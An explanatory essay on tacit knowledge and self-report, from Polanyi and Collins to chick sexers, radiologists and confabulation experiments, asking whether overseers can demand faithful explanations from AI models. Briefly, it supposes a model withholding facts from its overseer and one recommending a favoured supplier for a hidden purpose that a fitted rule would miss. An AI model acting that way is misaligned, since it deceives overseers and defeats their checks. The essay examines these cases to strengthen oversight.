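# Tacit knowledge in AI models, and whether oversight can demand reasons in words

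## What is tacit knowledge, and what would it mean for a model to have it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone does but that they cannot state. The usual example is recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but any description they gave of the friend would also fit many strangers. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described how the British police got round this by having witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. Even then, the picture was only one clue among others.

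AI models may similarly give good answers on grounds they cannot describe. This matters for oversight, the arrangements by which a person, an institution or a trusted system (the overseer) decides whether to accept a model's output. In many oversight schemes, the overseer asks the model to explain its answer, because the overseer often cannot check the answer directly but can hope to check the steps of an argument for it. Such a scheme has a problem if some of the model's best answers rest on knowledge it cannot put into words.

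### Knowing and telling

Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as the friend's face or the ball coming towards the bat, while relying on parts we don't attend to, such as the set of the eyes or the grip of the fingers. If we switch our attention to the parts, we lose track of the whole, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball. We have such trouble listing the parts because we rely on them without focusing on them.

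Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension* condensed the claim to "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the question of whether "cannot tell" means now or ever. For Polanyi's purposes in 1962, "now" was enough. Someone may study cyclists and find out how they keep their balance. Polanyi gave a formula in which the rider corrects a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. But people could ride bicycles before anyone had worked this out, and no human rides by using it. Whether some knowledge can never be stated by anyone is a separate and harder question.

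In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid one does not. Suppose the clever player teaches the stupid one every rule and maxim they can think of, and the stupid player memorizes them all. The stupid player may still play stupidly, because it takes some intelligence to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. If that intelligence were just knowledge of a further maxim, the player would need intelligence to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true.

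Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, who think it is. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Many of them add that one must grasp this in a practical form, since a learner who watches a swimmer and believes the instructor's "you could swim like that" may still drown. The dispute matters less for oversight than one might expect, because both camps leave room for a skilled performer who cannot explain. Ryle held that one can always state the reasons for a skilled action "in principle, if not in practice". Intellectualists accept that skilled people often cannot explain themselves, and reply that knowing how to do a task is different from knowing how to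 explain it. Ryle's chess player, who can recite all the right reasons but cannot play, is the reverse case and just as awkward for an overseer.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from being stated.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if somebody made the effort. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Laboratories in the United States had already built it and written instructions existed, but no one succeeded without also talking to someone who knew how. Collins later wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that this kind of knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear.

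Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living in one. Cycling in traffic and speaking a language both require some of it. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, at least "as far as we can foresee". The three kinds usually occur together, as they do in the cyclist.

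*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes two objections to this scheme, and both apply to AI. Collins treats cycling as less tacit once a robot could ride by the formula. But such a robot would not change what a human cyclist knows or can say, so Collins seems to be classifying tasks rather than anyone's knowledge of them. An overseer needs to distinguish the two, because a model may be unable to explain a task it performs even when someone else can. In that case, the overseer may be able to get the explanation elsewhere.

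The second objection concerns the lasers. Early builders copied a short electrical lead from designs that worked, without knowing that its length mattered. This may not count as tacit knowledge, because they were not responding to the length at all. Their leads were short only because they had copied them. Success alone does not establish knowledge, tacit or otherwise, so the same doubt applies to any machine that gets the right answers.

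### What a language model stores

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word (strictly, each piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the function behaves, to improve its predictions. To write a paragraph, the computer runs the function, picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. The function turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Some layers bring in information from earlier words, and others transform the result.

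What the model has learned about grammar or about Paris is spread across its weights, not stored in a file of rules, and the same weights contribute to many unrelated predictions. When a user asks the model how it reached an answer, it produces the reply the same way, by predicting words. Further training may make such replies more accurate, but nothing in the design guarantees that they describe the model's workings correctly.

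Collins would not say that a model's weights contain knowledge. He says machines can do things but do not share our social life, so we should not speak of them as knowing anything. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne also argue that models learn from written text and miss the talk among experts in which new scientific judgment forms. This worry is reasonable at the research frontier, where little has been written down yet. It is less convincing as a general objection, because one of Collins's own examples of collective knowledge is the rules of language, which language models follow very well.

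In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a narrower definition of tacit knowledge, based only on causes and not on awareness or society. In his sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not written anywhere in it but some structure inside it causes it to behave as the rule prescribes. Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know* (2025) places this between explicit knowledge, where a system contains a statement of the rule and looks it up, and mere conformity, where its behaviour happens to fit the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, so we can't tell from its correct answers which rule, if either, it uses.

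Davies set three conditions for this. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Answers that share a pattern must share a cause. One component should lie behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower, where a network that had merely memorised its examples would have a separate link for each sentence. Davies called this causal systematicity, and one can test for it by tampering. Change the component, and all the Eiffel Tower answers should change together while those about the Brandenburg Gate stay put.
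3. Inputs of the same kind must have some property in common that brings the shared component into play.

Davies thought that neural networks of the relevant type fail the third condition. Their internal pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so a shared component would have no single property to respond to. Budding replies that this requirement is too strict. The embeddings of a modern language model place words with similar meanings close together, and that closeness may be enough for similar inputs to follow the same path.

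For the second condition, Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored the activity bit by bit to see which parts brought back the right answer. Next they edited the weights there to change specific facts, for example so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These edits also changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts and mostly left unrelated facts intact, which is roughly what causal systematicity predicts.

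The fit was not perfect, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other places succeeded about as well, so the tracing step may not identify where a fact is stored. The experiment is still fair evidence that a model's various answers about the tower depend on shared machinery, but it is much weaker evidence about which machinery they share.

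Davies and Polanyi use "tacit" differently, though. In Davies's sense, as Budding explains it, a rule is tacit when an observer cannot read it directly off the system. A model can have tacit knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location in this sense and still be able to say where the tower is. In Polanyi's sense, knowledge is tacit when the knower cannot state it. Budding's argument therefore supports one of the two things an overseer has to worry about, that the weights can hold something that counts as knowledge. It leaves open whether models know things they cannot state, and settling that requires comparing what models do with what they can report.

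### What a request for reasons asks for

Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors and asked whether they would follow it up. They would not, though one praised the writing, the equations and the figures. Collins and Thorne discuss the physicists' reasons, which are reasons in more than one sense of the word.

Someone who asks for the reasons behind a decision may want its cause, evidence about whether it was right, or an argument that would convince a particular listener. Part of the cause here was apprenticeship, since years of training had steered the physicists towards some journals and away from others. Collins supplied that explanation himself, from his understanding of how science works. The physicists said that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the author had little record of scientific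 accomplishment. Whatever part these facts played in the decision, they are also evidence about whether it was right. A count of how often the journal's authors cite one another might convince an official who knows no physics and has to decide on a grant, although Collins and Thorne point out that nobody would know where to set the limit.

The cause of a judgment can be worthless as evidence for it. If someone dismisses a paper by saying "I was brought up not to read that journal," the explanation may be true but give an outsider little evidence about the paper's quality. Good evidence can support a judgment without having influenced it, and an argument can convince its audience even if it is unsound and had no influence on the decision.

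Which of these an overseer needs depends on the worry. If a model gives a correct proof of a theorem, the proof is all the evidence anyone needs, however the model produced it. An overseer who suspects that a model recommended a supplier for some hidden purpose needs to know what caused the recommendation, because a good case for the supplier doesn't rule that out. A self-report is an account that a person or model gives of how it decides or what it knows. Researchers call a self-report faithful when it matches how the decision was made, so faithfulness concerns only the cause.

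### How an explanation can fail

Physicists in Moscow measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, and for about 20 years no one in the West could match their result. The Russians reported values of up to 400 million on the standard scale, while nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million until 1999. The first Western success came only after a Moscow physicist had twice spent a week working in a Glasgow laboratory. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins used the case to list the kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories through personal contact when written reports fail to convey them. There are four main obstacles to a model explaining itself to its overseer.

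- The speaker has no access to the knowledge. Cyclists are in this position about their balance, and experimenters often do something a certain way without realising that it matters.
- The listener lacks the concepts. Budding notes that some structures inside a model may have no description in everyday vocabulary and still have one in a specialist vocabulary. Whether a piece of knowledge is articulable, that is, whether someone can state it in words that a given listener can understand and use, depends on the listener as well as the speaker.
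- The statement would be too long. Journals have no room for every detail of an experiment. A full record of a model's weights and arithmetic would leave out no step of the calculation, and no human overseer could read it.
- The speaker withholds it. The Moscow group apparently let Western colleagues go on thinking that its crystals might be special ones developed for military use. Withholding need not involve a plan: a model may fail to report something it could report because training has left it with the habit of not mentioning such things.

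Only the first of these is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Collins also describes a case that fits none of them neatly, which he calls mismatched salience. The speaker could state the crucial detail and the listener would understand it, but the speaker does not realise that the listener needs it, and the listener does not know to ask. Better questions, or a week in the same laboratory, will usually bring it out. They may also bring out something the speaker is withholding, but they do little when the speaker has no access to the knowledge. The person asking cannot easily tell which case they are in because, as Collins observes, relational knowledge "looks and feels just like the other kinds" until someone states it.

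## Can skilled people say how they do it?

Chick sexing is a favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, because the males eat expensive feed and will never lay. Combs and other obvious signs take about a month to appear. People farmed chickens for thousands of years before specialists in Japan found an earlier sign in the 1920s. A good sexer can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour and get over 98% of them right.

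Two psychologists showed in 1987 that much of the skill of chicken sexing can be written down on one sheet of paper. Yet many sexers say they often don't know how they decide. Richard Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), quotes one who remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." That sounds like tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

### A one-minute lesson

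Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of photographs, and failed. Then a newspaper ran an article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* how they watched and interviewed Carlson while he sorted several hundred more.

The sexer opens the chick's vent with the thumbs and a forefinger and looks at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. The researchers asked Carlson to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference. The bead bulges outward in males and is flat or dips inward in females. They sketched this, and Carlson agreed that the sketch showed the difference.

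They then wrote a page of instructions that took about a minute to read. It described where to find the bead and compared the male's to a ball or a watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree. Students and university staff who had never sexed a chick sorted 18 photographs, read the page, and sorted the photographs again in a different order. Their average rose from 60.5% to 84%. Sixteen others took the test twice without reading the page, and their average fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures.

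The novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar correlated the share of novices who got each picture right with the share of professionals who did. The correlation was .21 before the instruction and .82 after, where a value near 1 would mean that both groups found the same pictures hard and 0 would mean that their difficulties were unrelated. One photograph made a female's bead look as if it bulged outward, and all five professionals called that chick a male, as one would expect if they were going by the shape of the bead.

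The comparison is a bit unfair to the professionals. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. Professionals also normally hold a live chick and can squeeze the bead to see its shape better. The novices never learned to hold a chick, so they would probably have done badly in a hatchery. The study also tested only five professionals.

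Still, a rule that novices could learn in a minute reproduced much of what the professionals did with the pictures. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson could circle the right spot when asked. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. So a good part of their knowledge was probably what Collins calls relational, meaning that they could have put it into words if somebody had asked the right question.

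The rule does not cover the whole skill, though. The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their best. They spent most of those years on rare types. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard of over 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise the rare types by matching them to birds they have seen before, and suggest that an album of pictures would speed up the learning. An album would pass on the knowledge through examples without stating it in words.

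### Do hunches rest on cues?

Other experts besides chick sexers report knowing something at a glance. Britain already had some expert plane spotters when it began training people to recognise aircraft in 1940, under threat of invasion. According to Horsey, the spotters had no idea how they had acquired the skill, so the instructors had to work out a course partly by trial and error. Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they recognise a bird too far away for them to make out its features. They generally trust jizz but like to have it confirmed. Horsey describes a wading bird of a very common species that drew a crowd because it had lost its tail and nobody recognised its jizz. The birdwatchers identified it only when it came closer.

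Horsey thinks all these experts use separate cues without noticing. The best evidence comes from reading. Most fluent readers feel they take in a whole word at once. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", people often said yes. They had apparently turned the letters into sounds and mistaken the result for "rose". So a judgment can depend on parts even when it feels like a single impression.

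That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an impression has no parts if nobody notices them. But it does not show that the parts are always few or easy to name. Letters are especially convenient cues because people designed them to be told apart, and a breast X-ray has no such set of designed features.

### A glimpse of a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes sense that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is abnormal before they have found anything wrong with it. Researchers call this first impression the "gist". In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists 200 mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists rated each one from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal).

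Forty of the images contained a cancer, and forty came from women who stayed healthy for at least two years. Another forty showed no visible sign of cancer but came from women who had it at their next screening two years later.

The researchers scored each radiologist by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of abnormal images that a reader catches against the share of normal images that the reader wrongly flags, as the cutoff for calling an image abnormal drops. The area under it is the probability that the reader rated a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a reader who rates everything too high doesn't get a lower score.

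The median AUC was about 0.81 for cancers that were present and 0.65 for the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast. For images with no visible sign of the later cancer, it was about 0.555, so a typical radiologist would pick the right image in 55 or 56 pairs out of 100. This effect was very small but fairly consistent. Of the 23 radiologists, 20 scored above 0.5, and the result held when the researchers left out the two images with the highest ratings. Breast density, a known risk factor, did not differ significantly between the groups of images.

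A longer look doesn't seem to help radiologists much. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021), some radiologists had half a second to form a first impression and others had as long as they liked. Both groups beat chance on images taken before any cancer was visible, and the extra time brought no consistent improvement. People with no medical training did no better than chance overall, even without a time limit. Raat and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly which features produce this first impression, although earlier experiments suggest that fine detail matters a lot.

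It has been harder to settle whether radiologists can say where an abnormality is. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes experiments from 2013 and 2016 in which Karla Evans and colleagues asked radiologists to judge a briefly shown mammogram and then mark the abnormality by clicking on a blank outline of the breast. The radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones, but their clicks marked the right spot no more often than expected by chance. Evans and colleagues concluded that the first impression carries no information about location.

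Carrigan and colleagues ran a similar test with 12 experienced readers and got a different result. Random clicks would have hit the mass, the suspicious lump, 4.4% of the time. After a quarter of a second, readers who had correctly reported a mass hit it about 11% of the time in dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, and about 35% of the time in fatty ones. After a full second, those figures were about 24% and 55%. Many of the misses were close to the mass. In the dense images, readers correctly reported a mass but couldn't locate it no more often than you would expect from lucky guessing.

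Both results may be right. Carrigan and colleagues used only images with a single distinct mass, whereas Evans and colleagues included tissue distortions without clear edges. Readers also have nothing to click on in an image of a healthy breast when the other breast has cancer, or in an image taken before a cancer is visible. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that there are probably two kinds of gist, one that guides the eyes to a place and one that comes from the texture of the whole image. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. It also means that readers who say "I can't say where" may sometimes underestimate what they know, since they may do better when allowed to point roughly than when they have to be exact.

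A radiologist's suspicion may also help the patient even when the radiologist can't say where the problem is. Brennan and colleagues report that women recalled because of such a suspicion were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as other women to develop large, aggressive cancers over the next 3 to 10 years. The two studies they cite have titles about false-positive mammograms in general, so the range may cover more than hunches. Under current practice, a closer look that finds nothing overrides the first impression. This doesn't settle when to trust an unexplained intuition, but a rule of ignoring all of them loses useful warnings.

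### Describing the gist from outside

Outsiders found a description of the chicks that the experts had not produced, and researchers have partly done the same for the gist. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in an earlier gist experiment. They used a computer to measure 130 properties of each image's brightness and texture, then trained a program to use these measurements to tell the quarter of images with the strongest average gist from the quarter with the weakest.

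The program reached an AUC of 0.79 over all the images, and a separate version reached 0.83 on images that showed no visible sign of a later cancer. One of the most informative properties was skewness, which measures how lopsided the spread of brightness values is. So parts of the gist can be described. But the program predicted how suspicious an image would look to radiologists, not whether the woman had cancer, and it left out the middle half of the images, which would have been harder to classify.

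The description is also of little use to a radiologist. Anyone can look at a bead and check whether it bulges, but nobody can look at a mammogram and read off the skewness of its pixels. One statistician can state this knowledge to another, but it is doubtful whether the people who use the gist can put it into words.

Skilled people can still pass on a skill without putting it into words. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), fifteen people with no medical training went through nine training sessions in which the only feedback on each mammogram was whether it was normal or abnormal. Twelve of them improved, nine fairly steadily. Those nine got better even at images without a visible lesion, although they lost much of the gain within a week. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following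 perceptual learning* reports a similar effect in 20 novices who trained briefly on images of tissue samples. This kind of training is slower than reading written instructions for a minute, but it works for skills that have no such instructions.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Getting experts to explain how they do their work became an engineering problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers began to build expert systems. These were programs meant to match a human expert in a narrow field, often by applying a large collection of if-then rules. The programmers usually knew little about the field, so they had to get the rules from experts. This was so slow and difficult that it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

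Nigel Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, gives several reasons why experts struggle to explain how they do what they do. Long practice makes their decisions so automatic that they put them down to intuition. Some knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a pattern, may never have been in words. Experts also disagree with one another, and they sometimes make a good decision and then give a spurious reason for it, perhaps sincerely.

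The simplest remedy was to ask better questions. In one interview that Shadbolt reproduces, a geologist mentions looking at a rock's grain size. The interviewer asks why, and the geologist explains that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The interviewer can turn this into a rule that if the grain is large, the rock is plutonic, meaning it formed at depth. Interviewers also have stock questions for finding the limits of a rule. They can ask "When would you do that?" or ask what the expert would do if some condition were different.

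Interviews only recover what experts can put into words, so knowledge engineers, whose job was to record what experts know, also watched them work. In protocol analysis, the expert solves a real problem while thinking aloud, and the engineer records it and looks for rules in the transcript. Thinking aloud can make the expert perform worse, much as drivers get worse when they attend to every movement. A second expert can provide the commentary instead, but may misread what the first is doing. The critical decision method starts from a real incident, such as a fire the expert fought. The interviewer goes back over it several times, asking what the expert saw, heard or smelled at each decision and what a novice might have done instead.

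Some methods don't ask the expert for an explanation. In a card sort, the expert divides a set of cards into piles, names the piles, and then does it again on a different principle. Shadbolt's geologist sorted 18 kinds of rock seven times, by grain size, colour, density and so on. By combining the piles, the engineer could write a rule for identifying andesite with conditions from all seven sorts, such as fine grain, medium colour and density, and no olivine. The rule was long and partly redundant, but the geologist never had to recite it. Experts who do such exercises sometimes notice a structure in their knowledge that they had not consciously put into words.

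Experts tend to distrust artificial tasks such as card sorts and may feel they are doing badly at them. Yet Shadbolt reports that these tasks yield as much knowledge as natural methods, and sometimes more, and that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. This is a problem for anyone who judges an explanation partly by how satisfied the explainer is with it.

### Models that explain experts

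Language models offer another way to get an explanation from what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They started from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and used the interviews to produce a three-step guide. The steps were to work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it, each with a menu of options.

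Wang and colleagues had also collected 700 short exchanges between tutors and young pupils. Each ended with the pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply to it, and the reply an expert would have given. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, starting with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the pupil's effort. The rest include explaining the concept, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

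The researchers then tested the guides on 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each person read one of four guides or none, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guide the novices read | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
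| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The last guide did significantly better than all the others. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself in a separate test, its unrestricted guide scored about a quarter of a point higher than the interview guide. The exchanges clearly helped, since the guide that GPT-4o wrote without them was no better than the experts'.

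The paper's title overstates its results, though. Most of the advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the interview guide was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. Expert tutors can presumably say that one should be kind to a child who has got a sum wrong. Their guide does mention encouragement, but as one option in a long list, whereas GPT-4o's guide makes it the second step. This looks more like Collins's mismatched salience than knowledge the tutors could not express.

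There are other reasons for caution. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from two university websites as with its own guide, although they scored higher on usefulness with the guide. GPT-4o also did the main grading, and may favour the kind of advice it gives. But a model from another company gave similar scores, and eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (a correlation of about 0.7). The method also needs a capable model. Two Claude models from 2025 reproduced the main results, but the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku wrote guides that did worse than the experts'.

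### When someone else supplies the explanation

An outside analyst who has seen enough of an expert's decisions can sometimes find the rule behind them, even when the expert cannot explain them. The same should hold when the expert is an AI model. If a model gives no useful explanation of its decisions, an overseer could ask a person or a second model to study them and propose an explanation.

Such an explanation is a theory about the expert that needs testing. Biederman and Shiffrar tested theirs by teaching it to novices, as Cho and colleagues did with the guides. If novices do well, that shows people can get good results with the rule, but it is weaker evidence about how the expert decides, because two different methods can give the same answer in most cases. The chick sexers said they looked at the bead but also matched each bird to a type.

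This weakness matters most when the overseer suspects a hidden purpose. If a model recommended the best supplier in 99 cases and a favoured one in the hundredth, the rule "recommend the best supplier" would fit 99 of its choices and fail only for the one the overseer was worried about.

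## When people give reasons, are they the true ones?

A chick sexer who says "I just knew" admits to having no explanation, but people usually have one. Someone asked why they took a job or why they like a friend will probably answer at once. In 1977 two psychologists argued that such answers are often wrong, and that the people giving them usually can't tell.

Polanyi said that we know more than we can tell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) added that we sometimes tell more than we can know. On their account, when someone asks why you enjoyed a party, you consider why people in general enjoy parties instead of consulting a memory of what caused your enjoyment. You settle on "I liked the people there", and perhaps check that nobody you hate was in the room. Nisbett and Wilson call the belief behind such an answer a causal theory. People pick up most of these theories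 from their culture.

People's theories about what causes behavior are often right, so the explanations they base on them are often right too. But Nisbett and Wilson held that even a correct explanation does not come from observing one's own thinking. So a self-report can be faithful, meaning it gives the real reasons, without being grounded, which requires that the same internal causes produced both the decision and the report. For example, a person may report their motives faithfully by making a good guess that a stranger could also have made.

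### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson's most famous experiment was partly an accident. Posing as market researchers in a shop, they had tried and failed to influence people's choices by varying the smell of the clothes. In one version, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

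When the researchers asked people why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether the position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. Knit or sheerness, unlike position on the table, seemed a sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up a plausible account of one's reasons without intending to deceive.

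Other experiments had similar results. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising pairs like "ocean-moon" raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide." In another experiment, a power saw running in the corridor had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

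Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments also could not show that people would still be wrong if told beforehand to watch how they decided.

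Their strongest evidence came from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and measured how much each one changed the readers' ratings. They then asked the readers how much each detail had influenced them. They also asked a second group, who had never seen the file, how much such details would influence them.

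For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. The readers' accounts correlated −.31 with the true effects for how much they liked her, .14 for her sympathy and .11 for her flexibility, and the outsiders did about as badly. Both groups could draw on the common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, but common sense didn't help them with the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed. This is still a good test, even though later results have gone against their view.

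### Did the shoppers get it wrong?

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study with what they considered the right statistical tests, and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own thinking. Each correlation in the original study compares group averages on just five details, so it can't show whether the particular readers who were put off by the spilled coffee were the ones who said so.

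Smith and Miller also offered a different explanation of the stocking choices, which Newell and Shanks develop in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). People looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. They may have followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one." Since the pairs were identical, that rule would lead them to the pair on the far right. Someone who followed it was comparing quality and was right to say so. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

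This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, and perhaps of their self-knowledge, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on their answers. If the experimenter had laid out the same stockings in a different order, many of the shoppers would have chosen a different pair and praised its quality. Someone supervising a hiring panel that favours the last candidate it interviews would want to know about that bias, even if the panel sincerely cites merit.

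*Telling Just What We Know* (December 2025) offers a philosophical version of the defence. It argues that the stocking case does not test introspection, because introspection is aimed at the process of deciding and the experimenters asked about the causes of that process. It also argues against equating introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. This may well succeed as a defence of introspection. But "Why did you choose that one?" is a question about causes, and people normally hear it after they have chosen. Those who ask it still have to worry about whether the answer is true, whether or not it comes from introspection.

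Other evidence of confabulation does not depend on the order of stockings. In the experiment behind *Magic at the marketplace*, shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled what was presented as their choice and explained why they had picked it. The researchers had secretly swapped the samples. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. When they missed a swap, they were explaining a choice they had not made. Newell and Shanks are critical of the idea of unconscious influence. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with them that the case for it is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think that they understate the evidence.

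### Checking reports against a hundred choices

The stocking study gave each person only one choice, and none of the options was better than the others. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each person a hundred choices, enough to work out how that person was choosing and compare it with their own account. Researchers have since used much the same four-step method on language models.

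1. **Choose.** Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of the home, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.
2. **Report.** People then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said whether they had used them. The shortcuts were going by a single attribute, counting all the attributes they cared about equally, and noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.
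3. **Fit a model.** A computer searched for the weights and the combination of shortcuts that best explained the 100 choices. Without shortcuts, an option's value is the sum of each attribute's score times its weight. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.575, and the person will tend to choose it over a home worth less.
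4. **Compare.** The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. They also checked whether the person had named the right combination of shortcuts out of six possibilities.

The researchers recruited observers to find out whether people were just guessing from general knowledge. Each observer saw all the choices one person had made and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

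| | Homes, same set of choices for everyone | Homes, new set for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who named exactly the right shortcuts (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

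These results are much better than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest, and they also surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 of them, who on average predicted 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic. The group's average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

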